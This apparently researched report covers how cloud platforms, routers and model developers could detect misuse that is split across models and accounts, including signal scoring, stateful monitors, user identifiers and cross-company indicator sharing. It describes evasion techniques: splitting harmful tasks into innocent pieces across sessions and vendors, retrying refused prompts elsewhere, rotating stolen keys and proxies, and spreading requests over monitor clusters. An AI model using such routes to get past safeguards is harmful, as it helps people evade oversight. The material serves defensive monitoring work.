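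Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, considers OpenAI's design feasible but hard to verify, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). He also thinks that zero data retention (ZDR) shifts investigative work to the customer without reducing it. That seems right, and a large bank may want to do that work itself.

Customers also need some way to check the privacy promises. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads a team at OpenAI that builds this kind of infrastructure, proposes combining encryption with confidential computing and remote attestation. Confidential computing uses special hardware to hide a program's data from whoever runs the machine. Remote attestation lets an outsider check which program is running on it. Together they could let a bank confirm that the software reading its prompts is the version it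 approved and sends out only a category and a severity.

Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the problems that remain. A developer will want to update its classifiers whenever attackers find a way around them, perhaps several times a week, and each update produces a program that the bank has not yet checked. If the bank examines every version before accepting it, its protection will lag behind the attacks, but if it accepts updates automatically, it must trust the developer again.

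Metz reports that OpenAI is also testing private inference, which would hide prompts and responses from OpenAI even while its model is processing them. This would address the complaint that OpenAI's systems still handle the text under the current design, even though customers store it. It would also make it harder for OpenAI to observe how the safety software is working.

Testing detection from outside would be simpler than verifying the privacy promises. With the developer's permission, a customer could scatter a harmless imitation of an attack among ordinary requests over several days and accounts, then record whether an alert arrived and how long it took. The customer could measure false alarms by repeating the test with innocent work that looks similar, such as an authorised security audit. Permiso's test of AWS with one leaked key was cheap, and evaluating EFS or Private Safety Processing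 might not cost much more.

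## Detecting misuse spread across several models

If the student divides the five exam questions between Claude and GPT, neither developer can compare all five, but a cloud platform or router that carries them all could. More serious misuse can also be split across models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that people can misuse models together even when each model is safe on its own.

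### Actors who used several companies' models

In January and February 2026, a Russian-speaking actor broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. According to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), the actor used language models from at least two commercial providers. One model planned attacks and wrote most of the tools. The actor used the other for help moving further into a network, and once gave it the complete internal layout of a victim's network, including working credentials.

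The provider of the first model could therefore have seen a good deal of tool-building, and the provider of the other could have seen a live break-in. Amazon's investigators learned about both from a server where the actor had left attack plans, source code and victims' data open to anyone, not from monitoring model traffic. A more careful actor would have secured the server. AWS does not name the two providers, and it saw no sign that the campaign used AWS infrastructure. The case is good evidence that criminals combine models from different vendors, but it does not show whether an intermediary would have noticed the misuse.

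In 2025 OpenAI banned a group of Chinese-language accounts whose users had researched and refined automated phishing with ChatGPT. The users wanted to run the automation on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer's model, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). OpenAI had the preparatory conversations, but if the users carried out the plan, their later requests would have gone to whoever hosted the DeepSeek model. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), which appears to describe the same accounts, connects them to groups that two security companies already tracked. In at least one case, the email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages.

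A third case comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. A program requested fixed batches of 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image prompts. Claude does not generate images, so Anthropic thinks the image prompts probably went to other companies' models. If so, those companies received only descriptions of pictures, which would look much less suspicious without the false stories that Anthropic had.

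OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says that the company increasingly disrupts actors who appear to use several models. But none of these reports says that an actor reached two developers' models through the same intermediary. People who open ChatGPT accounts deal with OpenAI directly, and an intermediary could detect cross-model misuse only in the activity that passes through it. Nobody has published an estimate of how much does.

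### From separate requests to one history

An intermediary needs to record requests to several models in one format before it can judge them together, because hosts report tokens, errors, refusals and tool calls in different ways. A common record might contain the time, account, model, host and conversation, any end-user identifier that the customer supplies, whether the model refused, and a classifier's labels. It would also contain the text, or a link to it, if retention rules allow. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends similar logs to organisations that run AI applications. It suggests starting with the initial prompts and the model's planning, labelling them by apparent intent and grouping those with similar meanings.

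A combined record can show what an account does after a refusal. Suppose Claude refuses a request, and a minute later the same account sends nearly the same words to GPT, then to Gemini. Each developer receives one odd request, but the intermediary can see the whole sequence and that the user may be looking for a model that will comply. An ordinary application that tries another model whenever one refuses could produce the same sequence, so this would be one piece of evidence among several.

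The next step is to link the records to an account or, if possible, to the person or group behind several accounts. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) suggests using payment details, device fingerprints, login tokens and internet addresses, which are harder to spread across accounts than user IDs. An intermediary that bills its customers may have several of these. But links can mislead. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a group in Russia that was writing software for armed drones, but eight of the nine did only ordinary freelance work. A system would have needed to link the accounts to find the rest of the group, but giving all nine the same score would have treated mostly harmless histories as weapons development.

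The intermediary then scores each event. The simplest method would be to run one classifier over requests to every model. If the intermediary relies on the developers' own classifiers instead, it has to put their scores on a common scale, because a score of 0.7 for cyberattack content might be right half the time from one developer's classifier and only one time in 50 from another's. It could measure the difference by testing all the classifiers on the same set of labelled requests.

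The intermediary then combines the scores over time and sends the highest totals to a reviewer. The reviewer reads the underlying requests and may question the customer, restrict one model or suspend the account. If the intermediary stores no text, which is OpenRouter's default, the reviewer has only labels and metadata.

A running total can sometimes give a warning before the harm is complete. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that an agent doing a harmful task in pieces typically does something harmful, such as obtaining credentials, several requests before the one that completes the task.

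### Adding up the evidence

The usefulness of a combined score depends heavily on how rare abuse is. In an invented example, a platform has 1,000,000 accounts that all use both Claude and GPT, and 100 of them are abusive. A detector that examines each account's requests to Claude flags 80% of the abusive accounts and 0.1% of the honest ones. It flags 80 abusive accounts and about 1,000 honest ones. Its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are abusive, is 80 out of 1,080, or 7.4%.

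Now the platform adds a detector for requests to GPT, which also catches 80% of abusers and flags 1% of honest accounts. We assume for now that the two detectors are independent, meaning that among abusive accounts, and separately among honest ones, a flag from one detector doesn't change the chance that the other flags the same account. The GPT detector then flags 64 of the 80 abusers and 10 of the 1,000 honest customers that the Claude detector flagged. If the platform acts only when both detectors flag an account, 64 of the 74 accounts it acts on are abusive, or about 86%, but it misses 36 of the 100 abusers.

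Statisticians usually do this with likelihood ratios. The likelihood ratio of an event is the probability that an abusive account would produce it, divided by the probability that an honest account would. A flag from the Claude detector has a ratio of 0.8/0.001, or 800, and a flag from the GPT detector has a ratio of 0.8/0.01, or 80. Before any flags, the odds that an account is abusive are 100 to 999,900, or about 1 to 10,000. If the signals are independent, multiplying the starting odds by both ratios gives the new odds. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

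log(odds of abuse) = log(starting odds) + Σ log[P(event | abusive) / P(event | honest)]

With logarithms to base 10, an account flagged by both detectors scores −4.000 + 2.903 + 1.903 = 0.806. Since 10^0.806 is 6.4, the odds are 6.4 to 1 in favour of abuse, which is the same 86% probability as before.

The intermediary can store the sum as one number for each account and update it whenever an event arrives from any model. The absence of a flag also counts as evidence. If the Claude detector flags an account and the GPT detector does not, the second result has a ratio of 0.2/0.99, which lowers the score to about −1.79, equivalent to a 1.6% chance that the account is abusive.

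| Rule for flagging an account | Abusive accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude detector | 80 | about 1,000 | 7.4% |
| GPT detector | 80 | about 10,000 | 0.8% |
| Either detector | 96 | about 11,000 | 0.9% |
| Both detectors | 64 | about 10 | 86% |

The best rule depends on what happens to the flagged accounts. Suspending all 1,080 accounts that the Claude detector flags would be indefensible, because only 80 of them belong to abusers. Reviewing them might be worthwhile. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 180 hours and find the 80 abusers, if reviewers could recognise them. Reviewing the 74 accounts that both detectors flag would take about 12 hours.

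### When the signals overlap

The 86% figure depends on the two detectors being independent, which is doubtful because both examine the same customers, often doing the same work. For example, a company that tests other companies' security with their permission will ask both Claude and GPT about break-ins. Suppose such testers own 500 of the 1,000 honest accounts that the Claude detector flags, and the GPT detector flags all 500, plus 1% of the other 500, which is five. Both detectors then flag the same 64 abusers and 505 honest customers, so precision is 11% rather than the 86% calculated by assuming independence.

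In such a case, the GPT flag is worth much less than it seems. Among honest accounts that the Claude detector has already flagged, the GPT detector flags about half, so its ratio is 0.8/0.505, or 1.6, instead of 80. The correct sum uses this conditional ratio for each new event, taking account of everything the system has already counted:

log[P(A, B | abusive) / P(A, B | honest)] = log[P(A | abusive) / P(A | honest)] + log[P(B | A, abusive) / P(B | A, honest)]

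Here A is the flag for Claude and B the flag for GPT.

Duplicate events are an extreme case. If OpenRouter's software retried a prompt at another host, a system that didn't check for duplicates would record two events. If each had a ratio of 800, the system would calculate a 98% probability that the account was abusive, even though the second event added no evidence. Customers also send one prompt to several models to compare the answers, so an intermediary would face this problem constantly.

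The detectors' results overlap for abusers too, because someone who words a request carefully enough to get past the Claude detector will probably get past a similar GPT detector. The two detectors might therefore both flag more than 64 of the abusers, but the ones they both missed would include the most skilful.

The sum can also be too low to reveal real misuse. If each harmless request counted slightly in the customer's favour, with a ratio of 0.99, about 665 of them would cancel a flag with a ratio of 800. An abuser who also ran a busy translation business on the same account would then look innocent.

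An intermediary could remove duplicates, limit how much one conversation can add to or subtract from the total, and estimate the conditional ratios from past cases. Estimating the ratios is difficult because confirmed abusers are rare, and most of the known ones are people the existing detectors could catch.

Anthropic has published its own account-level score, which adds points rather than calculating likelihood ratios. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) applied it to 832 accounts that the company had banned for cyber misuse. An account can receive up to 35 points for the actor's intent, skill and evasion, up to 35 for how much the model and its interface could help, and up to 30 for actual or possible harm. The total ranges from 0 to 100 but is not a probability of abuse.

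Guru and colleagues also checked how much the technical skill component affects the ranking. When they left it out, the six highest-scoring actors stayed in the same order, and the ranking of all 832 hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.96, where 1 means an identical order). A component can therefore add points to the score without changing the ranking much. The score combines activity across Anthropic's own products, so it covers several ways of accessing Claude but no other developers' models. Every account in the sample had already been banned, so the results do not show how honest customers would score.

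### Experiments on split tasks

An Iranian actor made ten openly malicious requests to Anthropic's Claude, which refused nine of them. Claude's safeguards performed less consistently when the actor spread tasks over later, smaller sessions. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 espionage case in which attackers also divided their work into innocent-looking tasks, and Anthropic identified the misuse by connecting evidence from separate sessions.

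Researchers have begun to test defences that make such connections automatically. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, calls them "stateful defenses". They store a user's past requests and responses under a stable account and block the user if these add up to misuse.

#### Magnet: counting what an account has obtained

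Isak and Dressman built a detector that focuses on what the model has produced for a user. Experts first list the components an attack requires. After each session, a language model reads the answers and ticks any component they contain. The ticks accumulate under the user's ID, and the detector flags the user once the ticks cover a large enough share of the list.

In the exam example, the list would be the five questions. If Claude answered three and GPT answered the other two, there would be five ticks. Asking one question 20 times would produce only one tick, so Magnet avoids the double counting that makes a simple sum inaccurate. Harmless sessions do not remove ticks.

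The researchers compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios, which combined split attacks with harmless material such as real ChatGPT conversations. One judged each session separately. The second selected the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's whole history and judged them together. In the table, recall is the share of attacks that a detector found, and F1 is an average that is high only if precision and recall are both high.

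| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | about 95%, calculated from the other two figures | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Most of the improvement came from looking across sessions, and Magnet's advantage over the 20-message detector was small. In another test, the researchers flooded the history with copies of one session. With 25 copies, recall fell from 59% to 43% for the 20-message detector and from 73% to 66% for Magnet. But with 15 copies, recall was 71% for the 20-message detector and only 62% for Magnet, so the results varied a good deal.

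Precision would be far lower on a real platform. The test set was balanced. If that means half of the scenarios were attacks, the figures imply that Magnet flagged about 3.5% of harmless histories. Among the 1,000,000 accounts in the earlier example, it would find 75 abusers and flag about 35,000 honest customers, for a precision of about 0.2%. The false alarm rate may be lower for real customers, because some of the harmless cases in the test were failed attacks. But it would still need to be much lower before an intermediary could act on the results.

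Magnet analyzes answers regardless of which model wrote them, so an intermediary could apply it to several developers' models. Isak and Dressman have not tested this. Each of their attacks used one family of models and one user ID, and they expect an attacker who chose among families to be harder to stop. They recommend monitoring that works regardless of the model's provider.

Magnet's main weakness is that it depends on an expert list. An intermediary would need the list for a particular harmful aim before it could recognise a user pursuing that aim. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* treats the full set of harmful aims as unknowable in advance, so nobody can write all the lists.

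#### A monitor that compares different accounts

Brown and colleagues designed a monitor that needs no list of components and can connect requests from different accounts. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The software then converts the request and its context into an embedding, a series of numbers that represents their meaning. It uses the embedding to place the request in a cluster with similar requests from other users. Comparing a new request with the centre of each cluster is much faster than comparing it with every earlier request.

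Within each cluster, the software removes exact duplicates and adds up the highest suspicion scores. If the total passes a threshold, or if the new request is suspicious enough by itself, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether they belong to one attack. The system adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic, which is important because customers expect a router to be fast.

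The researchers hid cybersecurity tasks, split into parts, among ordinary programming and web conversations. With ten times as many harmless conversations as harmful ones, their monitor detected between 81.1% and 87.2% of the attacks while refusing something in 2.35% to 3.09% of the harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor detected 75.0%, with false alarms in 2.72%. With 100 times as much harmless traffic as harmful, their monitor detected 65.8% and the ordinary one 55%, both with false alarms in 1.47% of harmless conversations.

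Comparing accounts therefore helped moderately, but detection became harder as harmless traffic grew. In the earlier example, honest accounts outnumber abusive ones by 10,000 to one, a far larger ratio than in this test. Customers would also find it hard to accept false alarms in 1.47% of conversations. A platform with a million harmless conversations a day would interrupt 14,700 of them. If the errors were independent, an honest customer with 100 conversations would have a 77% chance of at least one refusal.

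Six people then attacked the monitor for two months with full knowledge of how it worked, using 1,159 user IDs. They found that an attacker could delay review by spreading related requests over neighbouring clusters, so Brown and colleagues made the monitor check several nearby clusters. Unexpectedly, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks more often as evidence built up, because attackers reused variants of the same prompt even after switching user IDs.

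This monitor would probably miss the student with the exam questions. It might cluster the five questions together, but it requires several earlier requests to be suspicious on their own, and a question about photosynthesis isn't suspicious. The experiment also does not show whether the monitor would work across models, because all the attack text it read came from GPT-5.2 and the same classifier scored everything. An intermediary would have to combine conversations with models that refuse different things, write in different styles and may come with different safety scores.

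### Whether an intermediary already does this

Microsoft, Google and AWS do not say in their abuse-monitoring rules whether they combine signals from models made by different developers. OpenRouter lists compliance among its reasons for keeping metadata, which could include looking for misuse across models, but it does not describe such a search.

Companies have a good reason to keep quiet about how they catch abusers. Their security teams may also compare a suspected account's activity across models by hand, without running a system that does so for every account.

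The *Magnet* study offers a little evidence about cross-model monitoring. Isak and Dressman ran 1,080 attack trials on nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all through GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that offers several developers' models. They report refusals by the models but mention no reaction from GitHub. This could mean that no cross-model monitoring detected the trials, or that GitHub knew about the experiment.

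### What would still get through

An operator can keep each account's score low by spreading work over several accounts. The Bangladeshi operator produced at least 1,500 headlines in batches of 15. That is about 100 batches, or three or four for each of the 29 accounts if divided evenly. But every batch had the same unusual combination of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts, which could link accounts that had nothing else in common. OpenAI describes another operator, a Russian speaker who used several ChatGPT accounts to develop parts of malicious software. ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests, so the operator asked for components that looked more innocent.

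Stolen keys make it even harder to link requests to one person. A French-speaking hacktivist described in Anthropic's report ran a campaign for a month by rotating requests among API keys stolen from other companies. An intermediary that added up scores by account would have split the evidence among the victims' accounts, as with Storm-2139's proxies.

An attacker can also use several intermediaries. If the student splits the questions between Bedrock and OpenRouter, AWS and OpenRouter would have to share information about the requests or the customer before either could recognise the exam. This would be true even if the student used the same model through both services, so even a perfect system for comparing requests across models would not be enough.

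Outsiders cannot monitor a model that an actor runs on private machines. Anthropic found that a consultant had used Claude to help build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished platform ran on local models, so banning the consultant's account stopped further engineering help but left the platform in operation. A China-based researcher likewise used Claude to develop software for targeting air defences and connected the software to a self-hosted model. In both cases, an intermediary could have seen at most the requests to Claude.

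Legitimate security work causes the opposite problem, since it can make an honest customer's history look like an abuser's. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets approved defenders continue work that its safeguards might otherwise block. In the earlier example, recognising the 500 security testers in advance would leave 64 abusers among 69 flagged accounts, a precision of 93%. An intermediary would have to run such a programme itself or rely on the developers' decisions. It would also have to decide whether to trust a customer approved by Anthropic to the same degree when that customer uses GPT.

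Some people do both legitimate security research and criminal hacking. One attacker in Anthropic's report, who had broken into two companies and extorted them, also claimed to have earned $2,000 from one and $5,000 from the other through their bug bounty programs.

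## How warnings and user identifiers pass between platforms and developers

A developer may have a suspicious prompt but not know who wrote it, while the platform that can identify the account may not have stored the prompt. The two companies can sometimes work around this by sharing limited information instead of the full record, such as a code that stands for one end user or an IP address that keeps appearing in attacks.

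### Identifiers for end users

If the student asks the five exam questions through a tutoring application with a thousand pupils, the model's developer can normally identify only the tutoring firm. OpenAI lets applications add a field called `safety_identifier` to each request, containing a stable string that represents one end user. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises applications to fill the field with a hash, or short fingerprint, of the user's username or email address, so that OpenAI receives no identifying information. An application can send a session ID for visitors who have not logged in. OpenAI recommends the field but does not require it. The field replaces an older one called `user`, according to OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier*.

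The same text always produces the same hash, a slightly different text produces a completely different one, and calculating the text from the hash is impractical. If the tutoring firm sends a hash of the student's email address with all five questions, OpenAI can tell that one person asked them, but it would have to ask the firm who that person is.

A plain hash hides an email address only from someone who cannot guess the address. Anyone with a list of ten million addresses can hash them all within seconds and look for a match. An application can prevent this by adding a secret string to each address before hashing it, or by identifying each user with a random number instead of a hash.

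Anthropic has a similar field, `user_id`. Anthropic's *Class*, a reference page for programmers, says the company may use the field to help detect abuse and tells them not to put names, email addresses or phone numbers in it.

In 2026 Anthropic also began testing a system that can pass on much more information. A company that builds on Claude registers its end customers as profiles and, according to Anthropic's *Create User Profile*, can then attach a profile's ID to each request it makes for them. A profile can represent a person who uses the company's application or another company to which it resells access to Claude. When access is resold, the system gives Anthropic a way to learn about customers who have no account with it.

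According to Anthropic's *List User Profiles*, a profile can include a real name, a country, hashes of the name and email address, the account's status and the date it was opened. A reseller that filled in all of these details would give Anthropic both the text of a request and the name of the company that sent it. But the details are optional and Anthropic does not verify them, so a reseller can leave them blank or make them up.

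Anthropic can also attach its own approvals to a profile, for instance for cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *User Profiles* describes a link that the reseller can use to send its customer to Anthropic's Verification Portal. A security tester who buys Claude from a reseller could then presumably get Anthropic's approval without becoming a direct customer of Anthropic.

### Blocking one user instead of a whole firm

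Applications benefit from sending user identifiers because a developer that cannot tell their users apart may have to block them all. OpenAI's *Safety checks* says that a classifier rates the risk of each GPT-5 request. If a firm's requests repeatedly get high ratings, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If such requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI ends the firm's access to the model.

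Identifiers let OpenAI act against a single user. At first it may delay that user's answers while it runs more checks. If it is highly confident that the user has broken its rules, it blocks the identifier, and every later GPT-5 request with it fails. OpenAI cannot name the user, but the firm that supplied the identifier can have notices about it sent to its own investigators, who can look the user up.

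OpenAI currently restricts identifiers only for suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, so these restrictions would not help with a user who writes fraudulent letters. OpenAI also cannot unblock an identifier. If it blocks a biology teacher by mistake, the firm would have to give the teacher a new identifier, but a real offender would also use a new identifier to get around a block. OpenAI asks firms to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, and a firm whose users keep breaking the rules can still lose access altogether.

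OpenRouter has the same problem on a larger scale, because a host may receive requests from thousands of OpenRouter's customers. Some hosts require an identity for each user. OpenRouter's *User Tracking* explains that OpenRouter sends them a hashed identity. If the customer supplies an identifier for its own end user, OpenRouter includes it in the hash and never forwards the original value.

If the tutoring firm supplies no identifiers, all thousand pupils share one identity at the host, and a block caused by one pupil can cut off the whole firm. Firms can also register their end users with OpenRouter and mark them as inactive, but marking a user inactive does not stop requests made in that user's name. To block a pupil, the firm has to refuse that pupil's requests itself.

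### Why the same person gets different identifiers

An identifier links requests only if they carry the same string. The table uses invented strings to show what OpenAI might receive if the student spread questions over several services.

| How the question reaches OpenAI | What the application uses | What OpenAI receives |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring application, directly | Hash of the email address | 7c31 |
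| Homework application, directly | Its own user number | user_482 |
| Tutoring application, through OpenRouter | Hash of the email address | e90a, made by OpenRouter |

OpenAI would have three identifiers and could not tell from them that they belong to one student. If both applications had hashed the email address the same way, the first two strings would match. But one application might add a secret string, or keep the capital letter in "Ana@example.com" while the other lowercases it. OpenAI advises applications to hash a username or email address but leaves these details to them.

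A user's history can be split even within one application. OpenAI's identifiers do not carry over between its interfaces or between sessions, so an application that uses separate interfaces for text, images and speech has to send the same identifier to each.

OpenRouter could link the questions a student sends to GPT and Claude if the application gave it the same identifier with both. OpenRouter does not specify whether OpenAI and Anthropic would receive the same hashed identity. If they did, the two developers could compare their records of that user if they agreed to. If OpenRouter makes a different hash for each host, only OpenRouter can link the questions.

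The email hashes in Anthropic's profiles might also let it notice when customers of two resellers have the same email address, if every reseller hashed addresses the same way. Anthropic's reference pages for the profiles do not specify a hashing method.

Matching users across applications reduces their privacy, because it requires a shared method that makes people easier to recognise across services and their addresses easier to guess. A secret string protects the addresses but prevents the matching.

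In every case the developer depends on the firm that runs the application to report user identifiers honestly. A firm that wants to hide misuse can send a new identifier with each request, so that one person looks like thousands of users. Thieves who use a stolen key through a proxy can do the same.

### Duck.ai removes the identifying information

DuckDuckGo, a search company known for privacy, takes the opposite approach in its chat service, Duck.ai. DuckDuckGo's *Do any of these providers see my prompts?* says the company removes metadata containing personal information, such as the user's internet address, and sends each prompt through its own servers. All the prompts appear to the developer to come from DuckDuckGo.

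The developer can still read every prompt and run a classifier on it. But if the student asks the five exam questions in separate chats, the developer has no identifier to connect them, and they arrive mixed in with everyone else's questions. The developer could probably connect questions asked in a single chat, because chat applications normally resend the earlier messages so that the model can follow the conversation.

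Most people who choose such a service want privacy and are doing nothing wrong. But when a user does misuse the model, the developer has two poor options, refusing individual prompts or restricting DuckDuckGo's entire service. Only DuckDuckGo could recognise a returning user, and only if it kept some information of its own.

### The metrics that AWS may share

Identifiers are attached to individual requests. A cloud platform can also send a developer aggregate totals, which show something about how customers use a model but don't identify anybody.

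In 2024, AWS told Bedrock customers on its abuse-detection page that it "may compile and share anonymized classifier metrics" with the developers of models on Bedrock. That version of the page survives in a third-party copy. By June 2026, AWS had dropped the word "anonymized". By October, it had removed the whole sentence, at least from the version of the page on its European Sovereign Cloud site.

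AWS may have stopped sharing metrics, or it may have only stopped mentioning them when it rewrote the page. AWS's earlier removal of "anonymized" is just as hard to interpret, because it never defined the metrics. AWS might have begun including information that distinguished one customer from another, or its lawyers might have thought the word committed it to too much. In April 2026, AWS still used the older phrase in *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*, which says that AWS may share anonymized classifier metrics about a group of Amazon's own models but doesn't name a recipient.

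Totals of flagged requests have limited value for finding misuse. Suppose customers send ten million requests to Claude on Bedrock each month, and AWS tells Anthropic that AWS's classifiers flagged 3,000 of them as cyberattack content in May and 9,000 in June. Anthropic would know that something had changed, but not whether the extra 6,000 came from one attacker, from 6,000 curious people, or from an update to the classifiers.

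If AWS added a random label for each account, Anthropic could tell a single attacker from many users. It still would not know who the attacker was, but it could ask AWS to look at the account with that label. The figures would then be pseudonymous, and AWS could no longer fairly call them anonymous, because it could trace them to a customer.

### Asking a platform to investigate a customer

AWS says on its abuse-detection page that it looks for violations of the developers' terms as well as its own, but the page does not explain how a developer can ask AWS to investigate or suspend someone. The companies may well handle such requests under private contracts or through contacts between their security teams.

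To make such a request, the developer would need an identifier the platform could look up, but not the customer's name. With Claude on Foundry, Anthropic could quote Microsoft's number for the customer's request, if Anthropic has it, and ask Microsoft to deal with the account behind it. With a router, a host could quote the hashed identity the router had sent, and the router could look up the account.

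AWS doesn't let model developers see requests on Bedrock, so Anthropic has no record of them and no identifying number to give AWS. Anthropic would have to learn about misuse another way, perhaps from a victim or from an attacker's activity on a direct Anthropic account. It could then give AWS an indicator, meaning a clue AWS can search for, such as an internet address, a payment method or an unusual prompt.

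AWS can check an internet address or a payment method against its account records. It could find an unusual prompt only in stored traffic or in new requests as they pass through, and it does not store requests to most Claude models. Even if AWS found the customer and suspended the account, it might tell Anthropic only that it had acted, and the law may limit what it can disclose.

### Indicators from the distillation campaigns

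The best public example of such sharing concerns distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors to do it with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

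| Developer accused | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says linked the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Identical patterns of use, coordinated timing, shared payment methods |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure, with timing that fitted its public product plans |

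The accounts averaged about 690 exchanges each, which would not be remarkable for a business customer. Anthropic gives an example prompt that instructs Claude to act as an expert data analyst and reason transparently. Anybody might send that once, but Anthropic became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

The developers used commercial proxy services, which spread their traffic across accounts on Anthropic's own service and other companies' cloud platforms. When an account lost access, the proxy service replaced it. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

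Warnings passed in both directions. Anthropic says that it shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. In some cases, industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms, which helped Anthropic decide who was responsible. For example, a partner could confirm that an internet address from Anthropic's records had also been used to send similar prompts to its own models. When investigators compare records in this way, they are carrying out a form of cross-model detection.

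Anthropic does not name the partners, list the indicators or report what the cloud providers did with them. It also has a commercial interest in the accusations, since the accused companies compete with it. Its account is good evidence that companies share indicators with each other, but it doesn't show how many accounts the cloud providers found or closed as a result.

Platforms and developers would have to share indicators quickly for them to be useful. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours. A proxy service that can redirect its traffic so quickly can probably also abandon a listed internet address before a cloud provider finishes checking it.

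Some distillation may leave no suspicious account to report. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, says that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but that purchases of other people's conversations are much harder to deal with. If a developer buys records of chats that ordinary customers had with Claude, the accounts behind them may be genuine.

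### The Frontier Model Forum

Companies also share warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit organisation that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the forum. Its members therefore include the companies behind all three large cloud platforms.

Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, from March 2025, reports that every member had signed a voluntary agreement to share information. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* divides this information into vulnerabilities (such as jailbreaks), threats and capabilities of concern. Information about a threat can include who may be behind an attack and technical indicators for recognising it. Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that might cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons.

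In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had used the agreement to share vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, among other things, and that this had helped them make their models safer. It gave no figures for how much they had shared and did not mention any suspended accounts.

In April 2026, a Bloomberg report carried by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* said the three companies were using the Forum to detect distillation that broke their terms. It relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

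The agreement may not cover much ordinary misuse, because the Forum defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or to manipulate them. A jailbreak clearly fits that definition, but using a model to write fraudulent letters, without attacking the model itself, fits it less well.

The Forum intends to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier model developers rather than routers. In the example of the student who splits questions between Bedrock and OpenRouter, Amazon, which runs Bedrock, is a member, but the Forum has announced no plan that would include OpenRouter.

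The Frontier Model Forum (2026) also argues that information sharing, incident reporting and incident response are separate tools, and that a mechanism that treats them as one will probably work badly. A request to suspend one customer seems closer to incident response than to information sharing. A system built for exchanging jailbreaks might handle it poorly, because someone would have to check the evidence against that customer and hear an appeal.

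### Comparing two lists in private

Suppose Anthropic has a list of people it has banned, and a cloud platform wants to know whether any of them are its customers, but neither company wants to hand over its records. If they exchanged ordinary hashes of email addresses, either company could identify people in the other's records by hashing guessed addresses and looking for matches.

Private set intersection is a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the entries their lists share without revealing the others. In one version, both companies use the same method to turn each email address into a number. Each company also chooses its own secret number. To disguise an entry, a company raises the entry's number to the power of its secret number, divides the result by an agreed prime number and keeps the remainder.

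In this example the platform's customers are Ana, Ben and Cho, and Anthropic has banned Ben and Dee. The agreed prime is 23, the platform's secret number is 3 and Anthropic's is 5.

| Entry | Starting number | After its owner's secret | After both secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, platform's list | 9 | 16 | 6 |
| Ben, platform's list | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| Cho, platform's list | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Ben, Anthropic's list | 4 | 12 | 3 |
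| Dee, Anthropic's list | 13 | 4 | 18 |

The exchange has three steps:

1. The platform sends Anthropic 16, 18 and 9. Anthropic applies its own secret to them and returns 6, 3 and 8 in the same order.
2. Anthropic sends the platform 12 and 4. The platform applies its own secret and gets 3 and 18.
3. The platform finds 3 in both sets of results. It was the second number to come back, so the match is Ben.

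Ben's entries match because the order of the secrets makes no difference: (4³)⁵ and (4⁵)³ both equal 4¹⁵, which leaves a remainder of 3. Anyone could work out secrets this small, so real systems use numbers large enough to make that impractical.

The platform learns that Ben is on Anthropic's list and that the list has two entries, but it cannot identify Dee. Anthropic learns only that the platform's list has three entries, and does not find out that there was a match unless the platform tells it. In another variant, the companies learn only how many entries match, which could help them decide whether a full comparison is worthwhile.

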